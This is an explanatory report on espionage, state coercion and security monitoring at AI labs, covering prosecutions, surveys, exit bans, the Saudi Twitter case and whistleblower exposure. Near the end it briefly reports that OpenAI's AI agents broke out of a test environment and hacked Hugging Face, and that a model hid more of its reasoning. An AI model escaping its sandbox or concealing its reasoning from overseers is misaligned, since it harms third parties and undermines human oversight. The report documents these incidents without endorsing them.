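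The reported accusations against Li involve no foreign government. If they are true, he took the files to an American competitor, which an engineer of any nationality might do. His nationality does not make the case evidence of Chinese espionage.

Public cases are a poor measure of how much spying goes on, because a careful agent may go undetected and companies and the FBI have reasons to keep investigations quiet. So the cases against Ding and Li can't show that state theft from AI labs is rare. They do indicate that courts have yet to uphold a finding of such theft, since the Justice Department had called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

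### The senators' proposed ban

Some members of Congress think the risk is too great to handle case by case. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, asking him to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories, the government research centres his department oversees. The ban would cover every site and all laboratory information and technology. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for American dominance in AI.

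The senators wrote that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access in recent years, a figure that excludes permanent residents. They argued that checking so many people can overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, and that the checks can't reliably reveal ties to the Chinese Communist Party. They added that even scientists with no such ties "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they have learned.

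Chinese spying on the department's nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s obtained secrets about all deployed US warheads, according to a CIA assessment cited by The Washington Times. The senators' strongest argument is that China can compel even honest people to help its intelligence services. Its National Intelligence Law requires citizens to do so, and a background check that establishes a scientist's loyalty today doesn't establish what she would do if officials detained her father.

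But the senators went beyond saying what Chinese scientists can be made to do and claimed that they "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". The figure of 3,200 approvals doesn't support that claim, because it counts the people who were let in and doesn't show how many took anything. Overloaded screeners are a good reason for the department to hire more staff or to do fewer checks by reserving close vetting for the most sensitive work. Party membership is also a weak clue, because the party has about 98 million members, a great many of whom have never had anything to do with intelligence.

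The proposed ban would also not cover anyone who had become an American citizen but still had parents in China. The Washington Times reported no response from Wright or the laboratories.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018, a campaign to prioritise cases of trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Prosecutors soon extended it to university researchers accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments from American grant agencies.

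Some of the cases involved real spies. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aircraft-engine secrets from GE Aviation and others. The FBI caught him with the help of a GE engineer he had tried to recruit. Catching spies this way depends on employees being willing to talk to investigators, and they may be less willing if they expect to become suspects.

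The department never published a complete list of the initiative's cases, so the usual figures come from journalists. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and fewer alleged spying for a state, because the act also covers ordinary trade-secret theft. Nearly nine in ten of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty by then, but this doesn't show how many were innocent, because other cases were pending and some defendants were abroad, out of the courts' reach.

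The government fared worst in its cases against academics. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by concealing his ties to a Chinese university. The jury at his first trial deadlocked, and the judge then acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA about the research grants, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer said the FBI had been under orders to find Chinese economic espionage and "concocted a crime where one did not exist". The university dismissed Hu after his arrest but later reinstated him.

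Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no case that prosecutors brought out of bias, but that grouping cases under China's name had encouraged a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said researchers' fears were damaging American science. The department kept prosecuting such cases under a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to create a successor, the CCP Initiative, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

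Olsen's finding and the critics' complaint can both be right. Prosecutors may judge each case fairly and still bring a disproportionate share of cases against people with ties to China if investigators look for undisclosed foreign ties mainly among them. A lab that searched only its Chinese employees' laptops would get similarly skewed statistics.

### Fear among scientists, and departures

Researchers have tried to measure how the scrutiny affected people who were never charged. In 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona conducted a survey with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. It covered 1,949 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students at 83 American research universities. Among the Chinese scientists, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9 percent of scientists who were not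 of Chinese descent. About half of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others.

One of the survey's questions is more relevant to visa-dependent employees. Among respondents who were not US citizens, 42 percent of the Chinese scientists said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay in the country, compared with 7 percent of the non-Chinese scientists.

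Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent employed by American universities (*Caught in the crossfire*, PNAS, 2023). Some 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them.

Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about worry, so these percentages could be too high for academics in general. The comparison group in the Arizona survey reduces this problem but can't remove it if frightened Chinese scientists were especially keen to reply. Both surveys also cover academics, not staff at AI companies. Company engineers don't fill in the federal grant disclosures that led to many of the charges against professors, but they may handle far more valuable secrets, so their fear could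 be greater or smaller than that of academics.

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. They counted about 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, when about two-thirds went to China. The rise began well before the China Initiative, and the number of Chinese scientists in America grew over the same years. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably also contributed, so the initiative's share of the increase is uncertain.

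AI researchers look more settled. Most of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Matt Sheehan tracked from 2019 were still at US institutions six years later. His sample is small and includes only people who had already chosen to work in America, so it doesn't cover students who now decide not to come. Still, it doesn't support the idea that scrutiny has driven most Chinese researchers out of American AI.

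### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good screening test will mostly flag innocent people when spies are rare. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody outside the intelligence services has a sound estimate of how many spies work at AI labs.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of whom are foreign agents. Its screening catches 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, it will catch 1.8 agents and flag 99.9 innocent people, so a flagged employee has a less than 2 percent chance of being an agent. A manager who hears that the test is "90 percent accurate" may wrongly assume that a flagged employee is probably an agent.

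The result depends on whom a lab screens and what it looks for. Suppose that 400 of the employees are Chinese citizens and that 100 employees, of various nationalities, can copy the model weights. One of the two agents is a Chinese citizen, and the other is an American recruited with money. Both are among the 100, because a foreign service would want agents with that access.

| Approach | Agents found or removed | Innocent people affected | Share of those affected who are agents |
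|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 2,000 employees | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.8% |
| Exclude all 400 Chinese citizens | 1 | 399 | 0.25% |
| Screen only the 400 Chinese citizens | 0.9 | 20 | 4.3% |
| Screen only the 100 who can copy the weights | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| Watch all 2,000 for suspicious copying, with a 0.5% false-alarm rate | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

Screening only the Chinese citizens produces fewer false alarms than screening everyone, but it misses the American agent. If both agents were Chinese citizens, it would do better, catching 1.8 agents for about 20 false alarms. Nationality can therefore carry some information about risk, but access is the better guide here, provided the agents are among the people with access. Screening by access would miss an agent elsewhere in the company, though he would also find it harder to take the weights.

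Watching for suspicious copying does well in the table because its assumed false-alarm rate is a tenth of the rate for the other checks. That assumption is plausible for conduct like Ding's, because few innocent employees convert hundreds of confidential documents to PDFs and upload them to a private account, whereas many telephone relatives in China. A lab that flagged every large download would lose this advantage, since engineers routinely move large files.

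More seriously, monitoring can detect a theft only after it has begun. That may be too late for model weights, because a single successful copy is enough. This is the best argument for vetting people before they get access and for limiting how many people have it. But Ding copied Google's documents over many months, so an early alarm could have prevented most of that loss.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the lab does next. A researcher who can explain an upload in a ten-minute conversation loses very little. If she is on an H-1B visa and the lab fires her before investigating, she may have to leave the country before the lab clears her. Cutting off her access to the weights while keeping her on the payroll would protect the model just as well.

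## How can a home government put pressure on a researcher abroad?

The senators who wanted Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories argued that China can force even a loyal scientist to hand over what she knows. A government can pressure a citizen in California in several ways, some of which need no agent there. Human rights groups call it transnational repression when a government threatens, watches or coerces people outside its borders, often through relatives at home. Most recorded victims are dissidents and activists, but a government could use the same methods on an engineer who can copy model weights.

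### What Chinese law demands

Article 7 of the PRC's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law" (in one English translation). It also requires them to keep the secrets of that work.

American officials tend to read this as a power to compel any Chinese citizen anywhere. The word "citizen" is not limited to people in China, and other articles let the intelligence agencies operate abroad and ask citizens for help. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security law, wrote in 2017 that the statute shifted citizens' duties from defence, such as reporting spies, towards offence. On this reading, a Chinese engineer in San Francisco who refuses to help the Ministry of State Security breaks Chinese law.

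The duty can also look much vaguer. Article 7 is a general principle that doesn't specify what help a citizen owes, set a penalty for refusing, or explicitly extend the duty to citizens abroad. The law does punish people who obstruct intelligence work, but declining to help may not count as obstruction. In 2018, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators a declaration by lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that Chinese law did not allow the state to order Huawei to plant back doors and did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries.

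Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, found the declaration unconvincing, largely because legal limits do little to restrain China's security agencies in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center thinks critics overstate what the text says, but he also thinks officials who want cooperation hardly need the text to get it.

For a researcher in California, Clarke and Daum's practical point matters more than the dispute over the wording of Article 7. Under any reading, Chinese police can't arrest her there for refusing to cooperate, but they can reach her parents, or her when she visits China. The duty also doesn't help employers identify risky employees, because it applies equally to every Chinese citizen, and intelligence officers will never contact the great majority of them.

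### Relatives at home

In 2017 people working for the Chinese authorities flew an 82-year-old man from China to New Jersey to tell his son, Xu Jin, that their family would suffer if he did not return. Xu was a former city official whom China wanted back on corruption charges. The following year two men left a note at his house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign, including a former New York police sergeant who had worked on it as a private investigator.

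American prosecutors alleged in 2021 that Iranian officials had offered money to the family of Masih Alinejad, a journalist in New York, to invite her to a third country where agents could seize her, but the relatives refused.

Xu was a fugitive and Alinejad is a prominent critic of her government, so neither case shows what would happen to an engineer with no political profile. Officials could be much subtler with her. A local policeman could visit her parents, ask how their daughter's job is going and mention her father's pension. Her mother would pass this on in their next phone call. The engineer would recognize the threat but couldn't prove it to her employer or the FBI.

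### Passports and exit bans

An exit ban is a state order that stops a person from leaving the country. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms, and over the past two years it has extended these controls to AI staff at private companies.

In 2025, Chinese authorities began by advising leading AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Staff at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, began handing their passports to their employer soon after it released its R1 model early that year. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls this an informal exit ban without judicial review.

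By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer, The Straits Times reported. In September China extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the requirement covers.

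The reported curbs apply to people who work in China, but China can also stop people who work abroad from leaving when they visit. Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of the AI start-up Manus, were based in Singapore, where they had moved the company's headquarters and core team before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned them to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report, says they faced no charges at that point. Beijing later demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

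Under rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, that took effect on 15 September 2026, officials may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on importing and exporting technology, or if they are deemed to endanger "industrial or technological security". People who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years from the day they return to China. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He added that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only when it applies them to someone.

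### What this means for a family visit

Suppose the engineer from the invented case wants to visit her parents for two weeks. The approval system for staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek doesn't cover her, as far as anyone has reported. The September rules could apply to her, because she is a Chinese citizen working abroad on technology China regards as strategic. There is no sign that China treats an ordinary job at an American lab as illegal, so the chance of a ban on any one trip is probably small.

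The ban would still do her severe damage. She couldn't work from her parents' flat, because opening controlled technology in China would count as exporting it. If the ban lasted six months, the lab might end her employment, and the disputed $100,000 payment could then deter a new sponsor.

An official who wanted something from a researcher visiting home might not need to impose a travel ban. He could mention the new rules over tea and ask what she works on. She could avoid this pressure by not visiting, but that could mean missing her parents' last years.

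A green card would not exempt a Chinese researcher from an exit ban. American citizenship would help more, since the September rules are written for Chinese citizens and she could ask US diplomats for help, but she still wouldn't be safe. As an example of the risk to US citizens, Chong pointed to Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen whom China took into custody in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government says China held him improperly, and China says he is suspected of breaking its laws.

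A government can also put pressure on someone who never goes home by refusing to renew their passport abroad. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusians abroad have to return home to replace an expired one. This is a serious problem for employees on US visas, who normally need a valid passport to extend their stay.

### How Saudi Arabia recruited inside Twitter

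Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees is the best-documented case of a state using a technology company's staff. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to work with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The recruitment began in June 2014, when he arranged for a group of Saudi visitors to tour the San Francisco headquarters. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), one of them was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

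Binasaker first asked Abouammo to get the prince's account verified, and passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job. The two met again in London that December, where Binasaker gave him a luxury watch and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Within a week Abouammo was looking up the private details of a critic with more than a million followers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* of 2019. Twitter's internal tool showed him users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a person.

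In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. He also called Abouammo repeatedly, and the U.S. Department of Justice counted seven calls on one day in January and eleven on one day in March. Abouammo left Twitter in May and later told FBI agents that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one of his reasons. Binasaker sent two more payments of $100,000 after Abouammo left. Abouammo said his Saudi contacts had paid him for consulting.

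Abouammo also told the agents that he felt bad about having introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. Alzabarah was an engineer who kept Twitter's service running, and his duties gave him no reason to look at users' private information. Prosecutors say he began doing so in May 2015, the month he met Binasaker. Middle East Eye reports that he is accused of accessing thousands of accounts.

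Late that year Twitter received a warning that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah, and its managers confronted him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that he then asked a Saudi go-between and others for help getting away, left the country the next day and emailed his resignation on the journey. He found work in Saudi Arabia at the prince's foundation. American prosecutors charged him in 2019, but he has never stood trial.

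A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo on six counts in August 2022, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five fraud counts. Investigators never recovered his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, so there was no direct evidence that he sent the data, but the trial judge found the circumstantial evidence significant. The judge sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and two of the payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

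In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld Abouammo's convictions but ordered a new sentence, and he left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for emailing the FBI a fake invoice, because he had made the invoice at home in Seattle and prosecutors should have tried that charge in Washington state. The ruling did not affect the foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The justices sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit (U.S. Supreme Court, *Abouammo v. United States*, 2026).

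The harm to critics inside Saudi Arabia may have been grave. At the sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account. In a separate civil suit, a man named al-Sadhan and his sister Areej, who lives in California, accused Twitter and Saudi Arabia of belonging to one criminal enterprise. A Saudi court had already sentenced al-Sadhan to 20 years. Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) reports their allegations.

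For an AI lab, the case is better evidence about bribery than about coercion. Saudi Arabia had no hold on Abouammo's right to live in America, and it recruited him with a watch and cash. Alzabarah was closer to the usual picture of a vulnerable employee because the Saudi state had paid for his education, but the published accusations against him describe persuasion and a job afterwards, with no threat to his family. Twitter could have stopped both men with ordinary access controls. It let staff open private data they did not need for their work, and it tightened those permissions only in December 2015.

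### Zatko's allegations about Twitter

Peiter Zatko, who ran Twitter's security until January 2022, claimed that the problem had continued. In a complaint to US regulators that July, he alleged that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents, who then had access to sensitive data. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September that the FBI had warned the company that at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security was on its payroll.

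No court has tested these allegations. Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and his account was full of inaccuracies. His claim about India describes a different method from the Saudi one. A government that can block a company's service or arrest its local staff can pressure the company into hiring one of the government's own people. That would work best against a lab with offices or many customers in that country.

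### Watching people from a distance

A home government must first work out whom to bribe or threaten. Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago from China in 2013 to study electrical engineering, bought background reports online on eight people for Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer whom an Ohio jury later convicted over GE Aviation's secrets. The eight were born in China or Taiwan and had careers in science and technology, several with defence contractors. Ji sent the reports to China disguised as exam questions. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

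Much of the information Ji paid for is now free. AI researchers put their names on papers, announce new jobs online and list their universities, so a foreign intelligence service can learn who works at a lab without sending a student to find out.

A home government can learn more from private messages. Many Chinese families keep in touch on the app WeChat. In 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat analysed files and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used the results to improve its censorship of users inside the country. The Citizen Lab did not show that WeChat passed those messages to the police. An engineer who talks to her parents on WeChat still has good reason not to mention her work or a visit they had from an official.

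### Which governments do this, and how often

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps the most widely used count of incidents in which governments try to silence dissidents abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) records 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have been responsible, up from 48 in the data to 2024. The six new ones are Afghanistan, Benin, Georgia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Freedom House lists China, Vietnam and Russia as the leading perpetrators in 2025.

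Detention and unlawful deportation made up 97 of the 126 incidents. More than half of all the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where neighbouring governments helped one another. Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February, and Kenya has admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024. Only ten were in the Americas.

These figures are a poor guide to the risk for a researcher in California. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan count only direct, physical incidents, so they would leave out a police visit to someone's parents. The true number of cases is therefore much higher than 126 a year. But the known victims are mainly activists, opposition politicians and members of persecuted minorities, and the count contains no evidence that governments treat engineers the same way.

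Official bodies mostly publish definitions and warnings rather than numbers. The FBI lists stalking, hacking and threats to relatives among the tactics it investigates, but it publishes no regular count comparable to Freedom House's. The UN human rights office issued its first brief on the subject in 2025. That year UN experts also criticised El Salvador for using Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue two human rights lawyers in Spain. Interpol had issued notices for the two lawyers and later withdrew them as politically motivated.

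Indian citizens are the largest group of H-1B holders. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Vikash Yadav with directing a plot to kill a Sikh separatist in New York, and described him as an Indian government employee at the time of the plot. India has denied that the plot was government policy. The case concerns an activist and does not involve Indian engineers, but it is a reason for labs to consider pressure from governments other than China's.

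US immigration policy can make a home government's threats more serious. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan warn that recent changes in enforcement are exposing exiles to the governments they fled. A researcher who has angered her home government has more to fear from losing her visa than one who can return safely.

### Has it happened at a frontier lab?

No known public case shows a home government using any of these means to coerce a researcher at a frontier lab. The Saudi recruits worked for a social media company. Manus was a start-up that built AI agents, and China openly restricted its founders over the sale of their business. Linwei Ding copied Google's files, but the judge found that he was trying to make money, and no threat to him or his family came up in the case.

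As with spying, the lack of public cases doesn't show whether coercion is rare or common. Anyone who claims it is common should have to produce evidence.

### Why a coerced employee might say nothing

Suppose an official from an engineer's home government has visited her parents and asked, through them, which of her colleagues can copy the model weights. She hasn't answered. If she told the lab, it could warn those colleagues and watch for other approaches, but she would put her own position at considerable risk.

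If a researcher reports that her home country's intelligence service is pressuring her, a sensible security team would probably take her off sensitive work while it investigates, because the pressure makes her a security risk. She would have no guarantee of getting her access back, and losing it could mean losing her job and, with it, her visa. Unless she has a safe channel for reporting coercion, she may reasonably conclude that reporting it is riskier than staying silent.

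Her parents might also be punished. Article 7 obliges citizens to keep the secrets of intelligence work, so Chinese officials could treat her report to the lab as an offence in itself. Many Chinese scientists in the University of Arizona's survey feared US government surveillance, and if she shares that fear, she might also avoid the FBI.

A researcher who had already given something away would find it even harder to speak up. Acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general carries up to ten years in prison. American courts accept duress as a defence only in narrow circumstances, usually an immediate threat of death or serious injury, and a hint that her father could lose his pension wouldn't qualify. Even if she had handed over only a list of names, she might want to see a lawyer before talking to anyone else.

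A researcher may also not recognise the pressure until late. Abouammo's contact with Binasaker started with a tour and a routine request about a verified account. An engineer might first get an invitation to speak at a conference in Shanghai, then a friendly question about her team. By the time an official asks for a file, she has months of unreported contacts that the official can threaten to reveal to her employer.

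## Can security monitoring expose or incriminate someone who reports a concern?

A lab that suspected an employee of hiding contacts with a foreign official would start by checking its own records of which files she had opened, what she had asked the internal models and whom she had messaged. An engineer collecting evidence for a safety complaint leaves many of the same traces, so a lab looking for a spy might discover that she is preparing a complaint, or mistake her for a spy.

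### What labs record about their staff

Labs say little in public about how they monitor employees. The most detailed account comes from the criminal case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device behind a television on 30 September 2026. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that camera footage showed Alfozan near the room several times, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Investigators also had the questions he had typed into a productivity tool about room calendars and where senior executives were. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that OpenAI's security staff found a second recorder when they searched a bag he had left unattended.

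Some of the evidence came from outside his job. The complaint cites prompts about building and hiding a recorder, sent from a chatbot account associated with his spouse. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he was in touch with a Saudi royal, and that the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven, and IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* notes that the complaint does not establish any Saudi government role. If the allegations are true, the records worked well, since the FBI arrested a suspect nine days after OpenAI's staff found a device with no name on it.

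Labs also have reasons to log conversations with their models. Just Security points out that an ordinary access log shows who opened a stored file, but an internal model can generate controlled information that no file contains. It therefore recommends that labs record employees' questions and the model's answers, partly so that a lab that finds an export violation can report itself accurately. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its most capable models.

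Leaks to the press get their own investigations. OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Its security team now reportedly gives published news stories to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The tool suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report in The Information, which relied on one unnamed source. It is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

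### Why security staff want these records

For years OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published by NDTV). The repository's size and complexity once gave it some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

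Some of the pressure for tighter security came from employees. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with board members after an outsider broke into the company's Slack. OpenAI dismissed him the following April over an alleged leak. He has said the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies that it did. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one Reuters source.

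When hundreds of people can open a file, a log may be the only way to find out who copied it. Tighter access controls would have helped Twitter, but they also reduce the number of people who could have written a complaint that draws on the file.

### How records can identify a reporter

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, and 60 of them can open the folder with the results of a dangerous-capability test. Twelve of the 60 opened the draft that contains a particular failure rate, and two of the twelve questioned that rate in a meeting. Someone then sends an anonymous complaint to a federal agency, which asks the lab about the rate. The agency keeps its source confidential, but the lab can still list twelve likely authors and will probably suspect the two who questioned the rate.

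The lab could easily be wrong. Someone other than the twelve people with access may have heard the number over lunch, and the two who spoke up in the meeting may have been satisfied with the answer they got. Access records show who could have known something, so even a short list is weaker evidence than it looks. If one of the two suspects is a Chinese citizen, an investigator may also use her nationality to decide between them.

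The lab could identify the reporter by accident. If the number also appeared in a newspaper, the lab's security team could open an ordinary leak investigation, and a search of the suspects' messages could turn up a lawful complaint to the government.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The best-known leak investigation of 2026 involved three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

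On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that hid more of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation and suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack. Security officers asked all three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired them about a week later, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

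OpenAI says the three researchers it fired repeatedly violated its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. In a public note, it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled, or how.

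All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

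An access log can show that someone opened a message but not why, as Wang's case illustrates. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

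Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers may have both broken a rule on approved channels and been inconvenient critics, and OpenAI may hold evidence it has chosen not to publish. The firings affect colleagues whoever is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Wang warning that people who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

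The engineer in the invented case would find a request to unlock her phone especially hard to handle. California law restricts employers' demands for personal accounts and messages, but it lets them ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Her phone holds years of conversations with her parents in China and perhaps messages to a lawyer about the test. If she refuses, she may look guilty, and she cannot easily risk losing her job while she disputes the request.

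### What the government can see

The US government checks visa holders in ways it doesn't check citizens. According to Hindustan Times, the State Department now reviews the online presence of H-1B applicants and their dependants, and tells them to make their social media profiles public. Officials say the reviews help them find people who are inadmissible on national security or public safety grounds.

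An employee who stays in the United States can usually extend her H-1B status without a new visa. She faces the review when she travels abroad and needs a new visa to return. A consular officer could then read her posts about AI safety, including any that criticise her employer or the administration's policy. There is no known public case of an officer refusing a visa over such a post. But she can't know how an officer will interpret a post, and once her profile is public, her employer and the Chinese authorities can read it too.

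Officers can also search her phone or laptop at the border, generally without a warrant. Under a 2018 US Customs and Border Protection policy, an officer could look through a device by hand without any suspicion. Copying or analysing its contents with other equipment required reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern. If a citizen refuses to unlock a phone, officers may keep it for a while but must still let the citizen in, whereas they can turn a visa holder away.

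Such searches are rare. The agency counted about 47,000 in fiscal year 2024, among more than 420 million travellers. Some groups may be searched more often than others, though. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had confiscated and searched devices belonging to them, their friends or their colleagues. These anecdotes date from the years around the China Initiative and don't show how often such searches happen now.

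### When evidence looks like theft

Officials rarely act on a complaint that offers only an employee's opinion that a report is wrong, so an engineer would want to show them the test results, the draft that was changed and the messages explaining why. To a security team, saving those files looks much like the start of a theft, because an employee with a grievance has reopened documents she had finished with, copied them and soon afterwards contacted someone outside the company.

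Ding copied on a far larger scale. A reporter who copies two relevant files is easier to defend than one who hurriedly copies a whole folder for fear of losing access. But frightened people do copy whole folders, and an automatic alarm measures how much they copy, regardless of the reason.

A lab that suspects a Chinese citizen of taking confidential information may think of economic espionage, whereas with an American it might think of a leak to a rival company or a journalist. Economic espionage under 18 U.S.C. 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft under section 1832. Copying a trade secret without authorisation can be enough for either offence if the person has the required intent, even if the copy never leaves their laptop.

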